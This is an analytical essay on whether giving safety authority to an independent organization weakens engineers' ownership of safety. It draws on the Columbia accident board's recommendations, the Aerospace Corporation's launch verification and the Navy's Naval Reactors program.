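# Whether separating safety authority from line management dilutes engineers' ownership of safety

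## Line managers, safety staff and technical authority

Organizations that operate machines that can kill people, such as rockets and reactors, must decide who judges when a machine is safe enough to use. Most give part of that decision to a safety staff, but they differ on how independent that staff should be from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. People who work on safety have argued about this for decades. Some fear that managers facing a deadline will talk themselves into flying with a known fault, while others fear that having a separate safety department will lead engineers to stop looking for faults themselves. Companies that train the most capable AI models now face a similar choice when they decide where to put their safety teams.

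Suppose that a week before a rocket launch, an engineer measures a valve and finds its wall slightly thinner than the drawing allows. The valve has passed its pressure test, and a replacement would take a month. The decision whether to fly with that valve could belong to the project manager, a safety officer, a senior engineer from another department, or several of them together. How that authority is assigned may also affect how carefully the engineer measures the valve, or whether she measures it at all. She might be less careful if she knows that an inspector will check it after her.

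### Who decides about the valve

The manager in this story belongs to line management, the chain of managers who direct the work and answer for its cost, schedule and results. The program, led by a program manager, is the organization that builds or operates this rocket. An independent safety organization checks or rules on a program's safety and does not report to that program. Technical authority is the power to set technical requirements and decide who may depart from them, so whoever holds it controls the rule on how thick the valve wall must be. A waiver is formal permission to proceed when the system does not meet a technical requirement. Stop authority is the power to halt a launch, release or operation on safety grounds.

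Under NASA's procedures, one valve with walls that are too thin can involve many people. The agency divides technical authority among engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. Suppose safety and mission assurance owns the rule on wall thickness. Under NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), whoever wants to fly with the valve must write down which requirement it fails, why meeting it is impossible or undesirable, how the risk to the crew and the public changes, and what else the program will do to manage that risk. The request must also include the technical authority's findings on its merits.

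NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010) distinguishes three responses to the request. "Approval" is the technical authority's ruling that the departure falls within NASA policy. "Acceptance" is a manager's agreement to the changed level of risk, which makes the manager responsible for the consequences. "Concurrence" is the recorded agreement of people who can neither approve the request nor accept the risk. If the valve could hurt a crew, the crew or someone who speaks for them must also consent.

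The technical authority can refuse the waiver, and the program manager has to accept the risk. When they disagree, under NASA's (2024) procedure for space flight programs, the dispute goes up both chains of command, as far as the agency's Administrator if necessary. Meanwhile, the program manager may "proceed at risk" if that seems best for the program, provided that the next level up in both chains knows about it. An objection from the technical authority therefore does not always halt the program.

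NASA's (2008) policy on safety and mission success spread the authority to stop work widely. The chief of safety, the chief medical officer, the directors of field centers and the centers' safety managers could suspend any activity that posed a hazard. Supervisors could halt work that put their own people in imminent danger. Ordinary employees could stop working on anything they believed unsafe and ask a qualified person to analyze it. This let an engineer stop her own work, but did not give her the authority to stop a launch.

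### The loss of Columbia

Much of the modern argument starts from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* describes how, 81.7 seconds after liftoff on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had caught it clearly, so they wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could provide. The board's day-by-day account, carried in Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, records three separate requests for images. On the seventh day of the flight Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who had a "requirement" for pictures, found nobody who would claim one, and ended the effort. The engineers assessing the damage took this as a refusal of their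 own request, though management had not meant it as a direct reply to them. Two safety officials, one of them the highest-ranking at NASA, had heard about a possible request and did nothing to obtain the images. Other safety representatives attended the relevant meetings but "were passive", according to the board's *Findings*. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, superheated air came through the hole the foam had made and melted the structure inside the wing. The orbiter broke up and all seven astronauts died.

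### Five things that "independence" can mean

NASA had safety staff in the room, and outside reviewers had complained for years that those staff were not independent enough. But the word covers at least five arrangements:

- who pays the safety staff;
- whom they report to, which usually means who writes their appraisals;
- whether they can stop work or only advise;
- who owns the technical requirements and grants the waivers;
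- who does the hazard analysis, the job of working out how a system could fail and whom it would hurt.

An organization can change any of these without changing the other four. NASA did something close to that after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. It set up a safety office at headquarters, outside the shuttle program, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Four years later the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that safety offices at the field centers still got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. In 2002 a task force proposed a different sort of independence, in which a safety function would hold one of "three keys" to certifying a launch, and NASA and its contractor would hold the other two. Such a key would let its holder stop a launch, but would not by itself let them write a requirement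 or refuse a waiver.

Three imaginary companies make the differences easier to see. Arden builds rockets, Brough builds reactors and Calder builds submarines.

| | Arden | Brough | Calder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rules or advises on safety | A safety office | Safety engineers inside the program | Senior engineers in a separate engineering department |
| Who pays them | The chief executive's office | The program | The engineering department |
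| Whom they report to | The chief executive | The program manager | The head of engineering |
| Advise or stop | Advise | Stop: no test starts without their signature | Advise, apart from refusing waivers |
| Who owns requirements and waivers | The program | The program | The engineering department |
| Who does the hazard analysis | The program's engineers | The safety engineers | The program's engineers |

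Arden, Brough and Calder would handle the thin valve differently, though each could fairly call its safety staff independent. At Arden, the safety office can send the chief executive a blunt memo, but the program manager can still waive the requirement. At Brough, a safety engineer can refuse to sign, and must then explain herself to the manager who decides her next raise. At Calder, the program cannot use the valve until somebody outside the program grants a waiver. This puts Calder's engineering department in a strong position only where a requirement exists, because its senior engineers have no waiver to refuse if nobody has written a rule about the danger.

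Anyone who claims that independence makes engineers careless should also specify which kind of independence they mean. Brough has taken hazard analysis away from the people who design the reactor, and they might lose the habit of thinking about what could go wrong. Arden has changed a budget line and a reporting line, and a designer there might not notice for months.

### Ownership of safety, and how it might be diluted

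Engineers own safety when they accept that finding and fixing hazards in their own work is their job, and act on it. An engineer who owns the safety of her valve measures it without being told to. If she finds a thin wall, she reports it without rounding the figure, and she follows up until someone replaces the part or shows that it will hold. NASA (2020) comes close to this definition in its governance handbook, which makes each employee responsible for "proactively identifying, documenting, and communicating any concerns". This covers finding and reporting hazards, but not fixing them.

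Legal or formal accountability is different from ownership. NASA's 2024 procedures hold the program manager "ultimately responsible for the safe conduct and successful outcome" of the program, and state that technical authority does not reduce that responsibility. The Columbia board likewise said that its criticism of the organization did not excuse individuals, who "always must assume responsibility for their actions", in a passage quoted by Spaceflight Now. Such statements establish who must answer for an accident, but they don't show how closely anyone read the test data beforehand.

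What people say about safety does not reliably show what happens in practice. NASA officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board concluded that this picture "did not reflect reality". Boeing's analysts worked through a holiday weekend to assess the foam strike on Columbia, after a contractor's manager had said that the work would wait until Monday. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who helped lead the assessment, pressed for images for several days. After learning that none would come, he drafted an email that called the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and reminded its readers of NASA's posters with the slogan "If it's not safe, say so". According to Spaceflight Now, he printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.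 Rocha had looked hard at the problem and reported it to his own managers, and a survey of his attitudes would presumably have found nothing wrong, but his warning went no further.

When ownership is defined by conduct, evidence could refute the claim that separate safety organizations dilute it. The claim is that engineers put less effort into finding and fixing hazards because someone else is charged with safety, and so find and fix fewer than they would alone. It is false if they find and fix as many or more. They might find more if they hate being caught out by an inspector. The mechanism that would make the claim true is diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for the tendency of each person to do less when others could also act.

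Separate safety checkers could weaken engineers' ownership of safety and still increase the number of hazards the whole organization catches. Suppose a rocket design contains 100 hazards and the engineers, working alone, would find and fix 80. With a checker behind them, they become less careful and find only 70. If the checker catches half of the remaining 30, the total rises to 85 and the rocket is safer. If the checker catches only 6, the total falls to 76, which is worse than having no checker. More generally, let *a* be the share of hazards that engineers find when alone and *b* the smaller share that they find with a checker present. To break even, the checker must catch a fraction (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) of the hazards the engineers miss, which is a third in this example.

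The effect of separate safety authority on engineers' ownership of safety is hard to measure in a working organization. Nobody has a full list of the hazards in a real rocket, so researchers have to count reports, and a rise in reports may mean better searching or just worse hardware. NASA also gained new safety offices after the Apollo fire of 1967 and again after the Challenger accident, when its engineers were probably more careful than usual anyway. Researchers who simply compared the periods before and after would attribute the effect of the accident to the new office.

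### Three positions and two questions of fact

There are roughly three positions on who should hold safety authority. The Columbia board wanted to take technical requirements, waivers and control of the safety staff away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. An older view in safety practice is that safety should stay with the engineers and line managers who build and operate the system, because a separate organization lets everyone else treat safety as somebody else's job and buries real work under paperwork. A third view is that the authority should sit outside the program but belong to engineers who still do technical work, so that auditors do not end up with the power to refuse a waiver.

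Some of the disagreement is about what kind of organization people want to work in, but most of it depends on two questions of fact: whether a separate checker makes engineers less careful, and whether schedule pressure overrides safety when nobody outside the program has a say. People who think that engineers stay just as careful with a checker behind them, and that deadlines override safety when no outsider can object, have good reason to side with the board. Those who believe the opposite on both counts will leave safety with line management. The choice is harder for people who suspect that checkers do make engineers less careful and that deadlines do override safety without them. The proposal to give the authority to working engineers is an attempt to address both problems.

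## The Columbia board's case for taking safety authority away from the program

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a chapter of its 2003 report to NASA's organization, where it argued for moving technical authority out of the shuttle program. Program managers have to care about cost and schedule, and the board reasoned that anyone who weighs safety against these will, over the years, give up some safety margin, usually without noticing. It concluded that the power to set technical requirements and grant waivers should belong to people who aren't responsible for cost or schedule.

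Managers must heed the budget to keep their jobs, but Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board, objected to how much else the shuttle program controlled. In September testimony to Congress, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), he said one office controlled schedule, cost, staffing, technical specifications, waivers and safety. If its superiors put the schedule first, that office could give up safety upgrades to meet it. Gehman called this "an excellent system if one's goal is to know whom to blame", but a poor one for keeping a crew safe.

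### How a program loses its margin

The board found much of its evidence that margin erodes in the history of the foam. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and because the shuttles kept coming home, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Two flights before Columbia's last, foam from the same part of the tank struck one of the booster rockets. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers restated their earlier assessments of foam loss and approved the launch. That flight went well, and nobody raised the foam at Columbia's review. Linda Ham went back to the reasoning behind the earlier approval only after foam had hit Columbia, and she called the reasoning "lousy" in an email.

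NASA was under schedule pressure because it wanted a major section of the International Space Station in place by February 19, 2004. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that every senior manager denied any schedule pressure, while everyone working directly on the shuttle described it as enormous. He added that the board did not think schedule pressure had caused the accident. The board was describing a slow drift in which nobody had to decide that a launch date mattered more than a crew, and such a drift is harder to prove than a single reckless order.

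Some evidence also points the other way. In most cases, the board wrote, the human space flight program was "extremely aggressive in reducing threats to safety". Major General John Barry, a board member, gave an example later in 2003 while answering questions from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. Engineers had found cracks in the liners of the shuttle's fuel lines, and the program had immediately worked on the problem and fixed it. The same managers, under the same budget, could evidently stop for a hazard that looked serious. They missed a faint and familiar one, so the Columbia board's premise holds best for dangers that people have lived with for a while.

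### NASA's safety offices from 1967 to 2003

A safety staff might notice this drift if managers cannot be trusted to. NASA had one, but the board concluded that it had never been independent enough to do the job. In the early 1960s the agency briefly had an office for reliability and quality, which was funded by the human space flight program and had disappeared from the organization charts by 1963. After a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in January 1967, Congress created an outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, and made NASA set up separate safety offices at headquarters and at its human space flight centers. Funding for those offices remained tied to the programs they were meant to oversee.

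The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident in 1986, wanted a safety chief who reported to NASA's Administrator and had direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA set up a headquarters safety office that July and abolished the post of chief engineer, but the new safety chief never got that authority. According to the board, when Columbia was lost, NASA had still not adopted the central funding that the General Accounting Office called for in 1990.

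In 1996 NASA began handing most of the shuttle's daily operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The agency now monitored the work through reviews and statistics, which it called "insight", and cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. Three years later, after several close calls, NASA chartered a Shuttle Independent Assessment Team. The team found that the safety organization still lacked independence and that the program was using past success as a reason to accept more risk. It wanted safety staff to go back to overseeing the program rather than serve simply as a "safety auditor".

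By 2003 a program "bought" safety services from a NASA center, and how much it bought depended on its budget. The shuttle program manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety and had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official held four safety roles across the center, the program and headquarters. Before each launch he ran a safety review for headquarters, so he had to independently assess his own work. NASA's inspector general had complained in 2001 that this job and the program manager's had nearly identical descriptions. The board called the position "a single point of failure", an engineering term for a part whose failure makes the whole system fail.

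The staff also had few ways to check anything themselves. The board wrote that they could either rubber-stamp the program's engineering or try to win an argument in a committee where the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability". Gehman testified that funding and promotions all came from the shuttle program. Once the program had taken a position, people in other offices hesitated to contradict it, even if the organization chart showed them as independent.

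The board's best-known numbers concern waivers. The shuttle's critical items list held 5,396 hazards. For 4,222 of them, a failure would destroy the orbiter and kill its crew. About three in four of those (3,233) had waivers, and more than 36 percent of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

The total number of waivers is weaker evidence than it looks, because NASA granted one whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part. Any spacecraft has parts that cannot have a backup, such as the shuttle's wings, so an independent authority would have had to grant many of the same waivers. The missing reviews are stronger evidence, because a waiver that made sense in 1990 may not make sense after ten more years of wear and new test results. A committee that examined shuttle risk management in 1988 had also found that the written reasons for keeping critical items seemed "biased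 toward proving that the design is 'safe'", which is roughly what one would expect if the people writing them wanted the shuttle to fly. Still, an independent office with too few people could have let its reviews lapse as well.

### What the board recommended

The board considered three options. NASA could improve its policies and procedures, which the board thought would have a limited effect. It could ground the shuttle, which the board rejected. Or it could change who controlled the shuttle's technology, which the board thought was most likely to work.

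Recommendation 7.5-1, in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations*, called for an independent "Technical Engineering Authority". This body would be responsible for technical requirements and for every waiver to them, and would build a systematic way of finding, analyzing and controlling hazards over the shuttle's whole life. At a minimum, it would:

- write and maintain the technical standards for all shuttle projects and elements;
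- be the only body able to grant waivers to those standards;
- analyze trends and risks in subsystems, in whole systems and across the enterprise;
- own the failure mode and effects analysis, which works out what happens when each part fails, and the hazard reporting systems;
- carry out integrated hazard analysis, which looks for dangers in the way parts interact;
- decide which events count as anomalies;
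- verify launch readiness independently;
- approve the terms for recertifying the shuttle, which the board wanted done before any flights beyond 2010.

NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". Under Recommendation 7.5-2, the shuttle program's safety staff would remain a separate organization, and the headquarters Office of Safety and Mission Assurance would have direct line authority over all of them, along with its own resources. Recommendation 7.5-3 called for NASA to reorganize the Space Shuttle Integration Office to integrate all elements of the program, including the orbiter. The office had previously handled every shuttle system except the orbiter, which the foam hit.

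Under Recommendation 9.1-1, NASA needed only a detailed plan for this reorganization before the next flight, and would then report to Congress each year on its progress.

These proposals would change who pays for the checking, whom the checkers report to and who owns requirements and waivers. They would also move much of the hazard analysis out of the program. They are less clear about the power to stop a flight. The board wrote elsewhere in the chapter that an independent safety function should be able to shut down flight preparations, but the list of duties mentions only verifying readiness. Barry told the nuclear safety board that the new authority was not necessarily meant to hold a veto, though it could probably exercise one. An office with sole power to grant waivers can ground a shuttle that needs one by refusing it.

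Foam strikes show how the board meant the new authority to work. Under the old system, a foam strike entered NASA's problem database only if somebody had declared it an in-flight anomaly, so the database did not show how often foam came off. The new authority would decide what counted as an anomaly, and its staff would have no stake in a launch going ahead. They would also do the trend analysis. Had it existed, the authority could have asked for tests of the wing's front edge before the accident. The board ran these tests during its investigation and found that foam from the tank could do considerable damage to the panels there. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that the authority's engineers would be rewarded for raising problems.

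In October 2003, after a dispute over whether NASA should have sent a new crew to the space station, Gehman explained to Congress why NASA needed a new organization and not just better managers. According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, he said that "the system did not take care of this problem itself". Senior managers might step in while the accident was fresh, but he did not want to depend on that a year or 18 months later, once pressure over cost and schedule had returned. NASA's history gives his argument some force, since by his account the agency became more careful after Apollo and Challenger and then slipped back.

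### The Aerospace Corporation's 2.9 percent

To show that independent technical authority had worked elsewhere, the board pointed to the Navy's programs for reactor safety and submarine safety, and to the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit company that has checked rockets for the Air Force since the early 1960s. Aerospace was the only example for which the board compared failure rates with and without an independent checker.

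Johnson (2003), Aerospace's vice president for space launch, explained the process to Congress in *Statement of Mr. Ray F. Johnson*. Aerospace makes no rockets and does not compete with industry for government contracts. Its engineers start work on a launch system while the government is still defining the requirements. They review thousands of components, procedures and test reports, and build their own computer models to check the contractor's results. Some of them work at the factory and the launch site. When they are satisfied, Aerospace sends the Air Force a letter confirming that the rocket is ready. After the flight, they analyze the data and apply what they learn to the next launch.

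Aerospace also requires those who want to launch to show that the rocket is fit to fly, rather than requiring skeptics to show that a particular anomaly will destroy it. According to the board, the engineers worried about Columbia instead had to prove that the foam strike endangered the orbiter, without the pictures that might have let them do so.

The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for the Air Force's expendable (single-use) rockets, against 14.6 percent in the commercial sector, and credited the Aerospace Corporation's involvement with the lower rate. A fivefold difference would be a strong argument for independent checking if the two groups of launches were otherwise alike, but the board did not say which rockets, which years or how many launches each group included. It took the figures from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum in September 2002, so they came from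 the same organization it credited with the lower rate.

The two groups could easily have differed in other ways. The Aerospace Corporation itself assumes, when predicting reliability, that a rocket becomes more reliable with use as engineers find and fix defects. If the commercial group contained more new designs, it would have failed more often even with identical checking. Military customers may also have paid for more testing, since some of their satellites are extremely expensive. The number of launches may also have been small. One failure in 35 launches gives a rate of 2.9 percent, and a second would double it. A fairer comparison would follow the same model of rocket, at a similar age, with and without Aerospace's review.

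Several national security launches failed in 1998 and 1999, although Aerospace had been verifying rockets for decades. Johnson attributed the failures partly to poor teamwork. He also cited a government review that blamed undisciplined engineering, made worse by the premature dismantling of the government's capacity for oversight. According to Chang's *Space Launch Vehicle Reliability* (2001), Aerospace's own study of launch failures grew into support for the review's work on failures between 1985 and 1999. The episode fits the board's view that cutting independent engineers is dangerous, but it also shows that a long-established independent checker does not guarantee success.

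The Air Force responded with more checking. *LVM Confidence Factor* (Conley, 2024) traces the present system of launch verification to the recommendations of that 1999 review. The system has about 500 tasks for validating a rocket's design and about 200 more that engineers repeat. The Aerospace Corporation acknowledges in *Launch and Reentry Safety* that commercial launch firms have "disrupted" the classical practice of comprehensive safety reviews, and it now also offers a more flexible version.

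Even if Aerospace deserves full credit for the 2.9 percent failure rate, it is an odd model for what the board proposed, because the company only advises. An Air Force commander hears from Aerospace, the contractors, the program managers and another independent review team, then decides whether to launch. Johnson stressed that this decision did not belong to Aerospace. NASA's new authority would have much more power under the board's proposal, since it would control the requirements and rule on every waiver. The low failure rate is better evidence for having well-staffed outside engineers who do their own analysis than for giving them final authority.

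### Did Columbia show that line ownership fails?

NASA's written policy already made program and project managers responsible for safety. Headquarters told them what to achieve, and they decided how. People who want to leave safety with line management ask for something close to this. On this reading, the board had investigated a case in which their preferred arrangement failed and seven people died as a result.

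NASA also had a separate safety office, which monitored unusual events, screened the shuttle's readiness process and signed the certificate that cleared each flight. A critic of independent safety organizations can therefore cite the accident as evidence against them. Managers and engineers heard no objection from the safety officials among them and may have felt reassured. Since NASA had both line responsibility and a safety office on paper, the accident alone cannot show which was the mistake.

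The board replied that the safety office had never been truly independent, and the funding arrangements support this. But this reply can explain almost any failure, because after an accident somebody can usually find a way in which the safety office was not independent enough. A better test would look at people who really were outside the program, many of whom had visited NASA.

Outside safety committees also missed the danger from foam. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that this had hit the board "right in the forehead like a two-by-four". In 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had even concluded that the effort to streamline the shuttle program had not created unacceptable risks. Gehman said such dangers are very hard to detect, so NASA needed people who would examine every departure from the specifications and had no interest in cost or schedule. Sheila Widnall, another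 board member, said that standing outside committees tend to lose their urgency over time. Both explanations are reasonable, but they imply that independence is not enough. The checkers also need to be close to the work and have the time and skill to understand it.

The proposed authority would also have faced some schedule pressure. Gehman said that it should be independent of the shuttle program but remain within NASA. But he also told the committee that some of the pressure on NASA came from Congress and the White House, and some employees attributed the 2004 station deadline to the Administrator personally. Separate funding would protect the authority's engineers from a program manager who disliked their findings, but it would protect them less from an Administrator who had promised to meet a deadline.

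### The risk of another layer

The board's own chapter contains much that critics of safety bureaucracy could quote. The board wrote that Shuttle managers and engineers had "deferred to layered and cumbersome regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety". Detailed procedures had produced huge amounts of data but little useful communication. Safety managers complained that the main problem database was slow and awkward, and only expert users could get much out of its section on waivers.

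The board also drew on normal accident theory, which holds that complicated organizations running complicated machines will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. Extra safeguards add to the complexity and can interact in unexpected ways. The board therefore concluded that "additional protective layers are not always the best choice", but it also recommended a new authority with at least eight duties, alongside a strengthened safety office.

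The board's defense was that the new authority would take over decisions the program had been making, not review them a second time. This would avoid some duplication, but it strengthens the worry about ownership. The board itself found that system safety engineering had become "separated from mainstream engineering" and was too weak to affect the shuttle's design. Moving hazard analysis to another organization could widen that separation, unless the engineers who designed the parts also kept doing the analysis.

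A member of the nuclear safety board, A. J. Eggenberger, put this objection to Barry. He feared a project would start sending every difficult question to the authority and neglect its own engineering. He also thought the project should maintain standards, study trends and analyze hazards, and that a list assigning those jobs to someone else implied otherwise. Barry replied that safety remained everyone's responsibility, and that a program manager could not hand it over and treat the authority's approval as sufficient. He thought the Columbia board had meant the authority's work as a second check. He admitted the arrangement would be cumbersome, and compared it to the checks and balances among Congress, the President and the courts.

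Barry's version is easier to defend than the written recommendation, which gave the authority ownership of the hazard systems and did not say what the program's engineers would still do. He also said that the board had told NASA what to do and left the agency to work out how. A designer's willingness to spend more time on a hazard analysis would depend largely on how NASA did that.

Congress asked Aerospace how it kept the Air Force from feeling absolved of responsibility for safety. Johnson answered that the commander still had to certify the rocket and make the final decision to launch. That makes the commander accountable for a failure, but an engineer at the rocket factory might still check a weld less carefully because she knows someone from Aerospace will look at it next.

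## The case for leaving safety with the engineers who build and operate

People who would leave safety with line management worry that an engineer like the one at the rocket factory may stop looking for flaws if her company tells her that safety belongs to another department. She is closer to the weld than anyone from Aerospace, so she has the best chance of noticing a flaw in it. The safety department cannot see the weld, so it will ask her for forms, and she will fill them in during hours she could have spent checking welds.

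One of the best real examples supporting these arguments about knowledge, responsibility and friction is Naval Reactors, the office that has run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion since 1948. The Columbia board cited the Navy's reactor program to show that independent technical authority works. But a NASA benchmarking report (2003), finished a few weeks before the board's own, concluded that Naval Reactors had built safety into everyday work so thoroughly that a safety office was "unnecessary". By then the program had operated for more than 5,400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) without a reactor accident.

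### What the people doing the work can see

Accidents often begin with small problems, and the people who handle the equipment every day are the most likely to notice them. Naval Reactors pictures its problems as a pyramid, with a reactor accident at the top and minor deficiencies at the bottom, and tries to fix the ones at the bottom. Future commanding officers in training hear one instructor lecture on megacuries of radioactivity and another on picocuries, a unit a billion billion times smaller. They are supposed to worry about the picocuries so that they never have to deal with the megacuries.

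A ship's crew lives with its reactor for two or three years at a time, and the Navy assigns a crew to a new ship years before the reactor starts. Crews and training sites report blown fuses and loose wires. A safety officer who works elsewhere would learn of a loose wire only if someone who had seen it thought it worth reporting.

The knowledge also has to reach whoever makes the decision. Rodney Rocha understood why NASA needed pictures of Columbia's wing, but he could not order them. Naval Reactors tries to avoid this problem by having few layers of management. About 25 section heads at headquarters report directly to the admiral in charge, generally with no more than two technical levels below them. The heads of field offices and the main contractors also speak to the admiral privately at least every two weeks. According to SpaceRef, Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, told Congress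 that he heard about safety problems as they happened, without layers of managers filtering them.

The managers must also understand what they hear. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded Naval Reactors and ran it for 34 years, testified to Congress two months after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979), he mocked the idea that a degree in management qualifies someone to run anything, "including the Presidency, Congress, or the Vatican". He preferred to turn good engineers into managers. When NASA's team visited, everyone in Naval Reactors' management had technical training, even the head of public communications.

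Closeness to the work also has a drawback. In the same testimony, Rickover warned that people who have spent a lot of time on a project feel responsible for it, become possessive, and find it hard to admit that something they believed was wrong. An engineer who inspects her weld carefully because she takes pride in it could also be slow to believe that it is bad. Similarly, the people who knew most about the shuttle's foam had also grown used to seeing it fall off. Engineers' knowledge of the hardware is a strong reason to keep hazard analysis close to them, but a weaker reason to give them the final decision.

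### When safety becomes somebody else's job

Rickover testified that when people share responsibility, "no one is responsible". He compared the usual government arrangement to Thomas Nast's cartoon of the Tweed Ring, in which corrupt New York politicians stand in a circle, each pointing a thumb at his neighbor. His solution was to put one person in charge of the whole program, instead of dividing research, construction, training and operation, and repairs among different people. That person would hold a post in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that then controlled nuclear technology.

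In *Technical Culture & Safety*, a set of slides from Naval Reactors, Mosquera (2004) wrote that concern for safety had to run through the whole organization and could not be "the main purview of an oversight group". Mosquera also wrote that everyone should feel responsible for the whole, not just for their own piece.

Rickover despised shared responsibility. Naval Reactors reconciled outside review with that view through one of his sayings, which NASA reprinted: "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." In practice, every technical decision has an author, and reviewers become responsible for their own judgment without relieving the author of responsibility for the decision. The two Energy Department laboratories that design the Navy's reactors have a similar rule. Line organizations have the primary responsibility for reactor safety, and outside reviews do not diminish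 it.

Rickover's saying is about how people ought to feel when someone checks their work. It isn't evidence that they do, which is a question for experiments on shared checking. The laboratories evidently saw a danger, because they cautioned their workers not to let audits weaken their sense of responsibility, but they kept the auditors.

Before a team from Naval Reactors headquarters inspects a shipyard, the yard has to assess itself and list its own weaknesses. The team then looks for problems and criticizes the yard for any that its own assessment missed, so a shipyard manager who relied on the inspectors to find faults would get a worse report. Storm Kauffman, who ran the reactor safety section, told the nuclear safety board in September 2003 that contractors should work as if Naval Reactors weren't there. He added that the sites themselves started most work stoppages, because they knew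 how serious it was if a Naval Reactors representative had to step in.

This is only a senior official's impression, and Kauffman gave no figures. But it suggests that whether inspectors dilute engineers' ownership of safety may depend on what they do with the mistakes they find. An engineer has reason to relax if an inspector quietly corrects her mistakes, but to look harder if he records that she missed them. Recording them might also tempt her to hide mistakes, so it works only if honest reports don't get people into trouble. Naval Reactors tries to protect honesty by meeting soon after each problem to establish the facts without assigning blame.

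### How Naval Reactors would handle the thin valve

Suppose the thin-walled valve were part of a submarine's reactor instead of a rocket. NASA's account of how Naval Reactors makes technical decisions shows how many people would have to agree before the submarine could use it.

An engineer at one of the two laboratories would write a letter recommending whether to keep or replace the valve. The laboratory must reach its own view without asking headquarters to agree in advance. If a colleague objects, the letter has to record the objection and explain why the laboratory did not act on it. If the objection concerns reactor safety, someone must also discuss it with the laboratory's general manager.

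At headquarters, the letter goes to the engineer responsible for that part, called the cognizant engineer, who sends it around for comment. She then writes the reply herself and circulates it, on what the staff call "tissues", to the people whose agreement she needs. A pink copy goes to the admiral, who can put the reply on hold. For a valve, the reviewers would include the engineers in charge of components and fluid systems, the ship's project officer, and perhaps specialists in materials or reactor safety. Each reviewer must be satisfied that the answer is right in their own field and that the action makes sense overall.

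If the engineers cannot agree, their section heads try to settle it. If that fails, whoever still disagrees writes a dissent. The admiral hears both sides and can decide or ask for more analysis. Kauffman told the nuclear safety board that Bowman could hardly believe it when his staff brought him an issue and said that nobody disagreed.

NASA's word "unnecessary" is a little misleading, because the reactor safety section takes part in this process. The section analyzes possible accidents and reviews other people's decisions. Its head has no equipment to deliver, so he is relatively free from pressure to trade requirements against cost. But the section has no special veto. If Kauffman objected to the valve, his objection would go up to the admiral, just as a materials expert's would. If he agreed, the cognizant engineer would still be just as responsible for the valve's safety.

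Naval Reactors also usually refused requests for waivers, its deputy director, Thomas Beckett, told the nuclear safety board. When an exception seemed reasonable, headquarters was more likely to conclude that the requirement was too narrow and rewrite it than to grant a waiver. NASA, by contrast, often wrote requirements as ambitious goals, expecting that some designs would fall short and need waivers. Rewriting a requirement obliges engineers to say what is good enough for every ship, which is harder to do carelessly than making an exception for one. A low number of waivers does not by itself make a reactor safer, though, since a loosened requirement can also let a bad part through.

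### Why both sides claim Naval Reactors

The Columbia board treated Naval Reactors as a model for taking technical authority away from a program. NASA's team found that Naval Reactors was structured more like the shuttle program than like the Navy's separate submarine safety program, in which program managers need the approval of an outside chief engineer. Naval Reactors and the shuttle program both mostly settled technical disputes within their own chains of command, but they differed in who had authority there.

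| | Shuttle program before the loss of Columbia | Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls technical requirements | Program and project managers | Managers of the technical sections |
| Who settles a technical dispute | The program manager, after hearing from a board of advisers | The technical sections, by agreement, or else the director |
| What safety staff can do if they object | Appeal to a center director or to headquarters | Write a dissent, which goes to the director |
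| Who runs cost and schedule | The program manager | Project officers, under the same director |

The last row poses a problem for the board's argument. Gehman had complained about how much a single shuttle office controlled, but the director of Naval Reactors controls much the same things and, by his own account, also serves as its chief safety officer. Beckett acknowledged the trade-off this involves, telling the nuclear safety board that the safest reactor is one that is shut down, but that such a reactor is "not very productive". The Navy's first prototype had so many safety interlocks, devices that block operation unless certain conditions hold, that it could not run, so Rickover disabled some of them.

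Still, the director has a kind of independence that the shuttle program manager lacked. Bowman (2003) explained in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* that the law gives the director an eight-year term, the rank of four-star admiral and decision-making posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department. The director has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy on nuclear matters. A manager who wants a submarine finished sooner cannot easily replace the person responsible for its reactor.

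Rickover gave an example of the pressure this position has to withstand. People often urged him to reduce the radiation shielding so that new ships could be smaller and lighter. He calculated that removing 100 tons would make a typical submarine only 2 percent lighter and expose the crew to ten times as much radiation. He refused, but an engineer who depended on the shipbuilding manager for her next promotion would have found that harder.

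The contractors that run the laboratories receive a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they do not earn more by finishing a design early. Beckett acknowledged that shipbuilding contracts contain incentives on cost and schedule. The arrangement therefore protects the reactor's designers from financial pressure better than it protects the shipyards.

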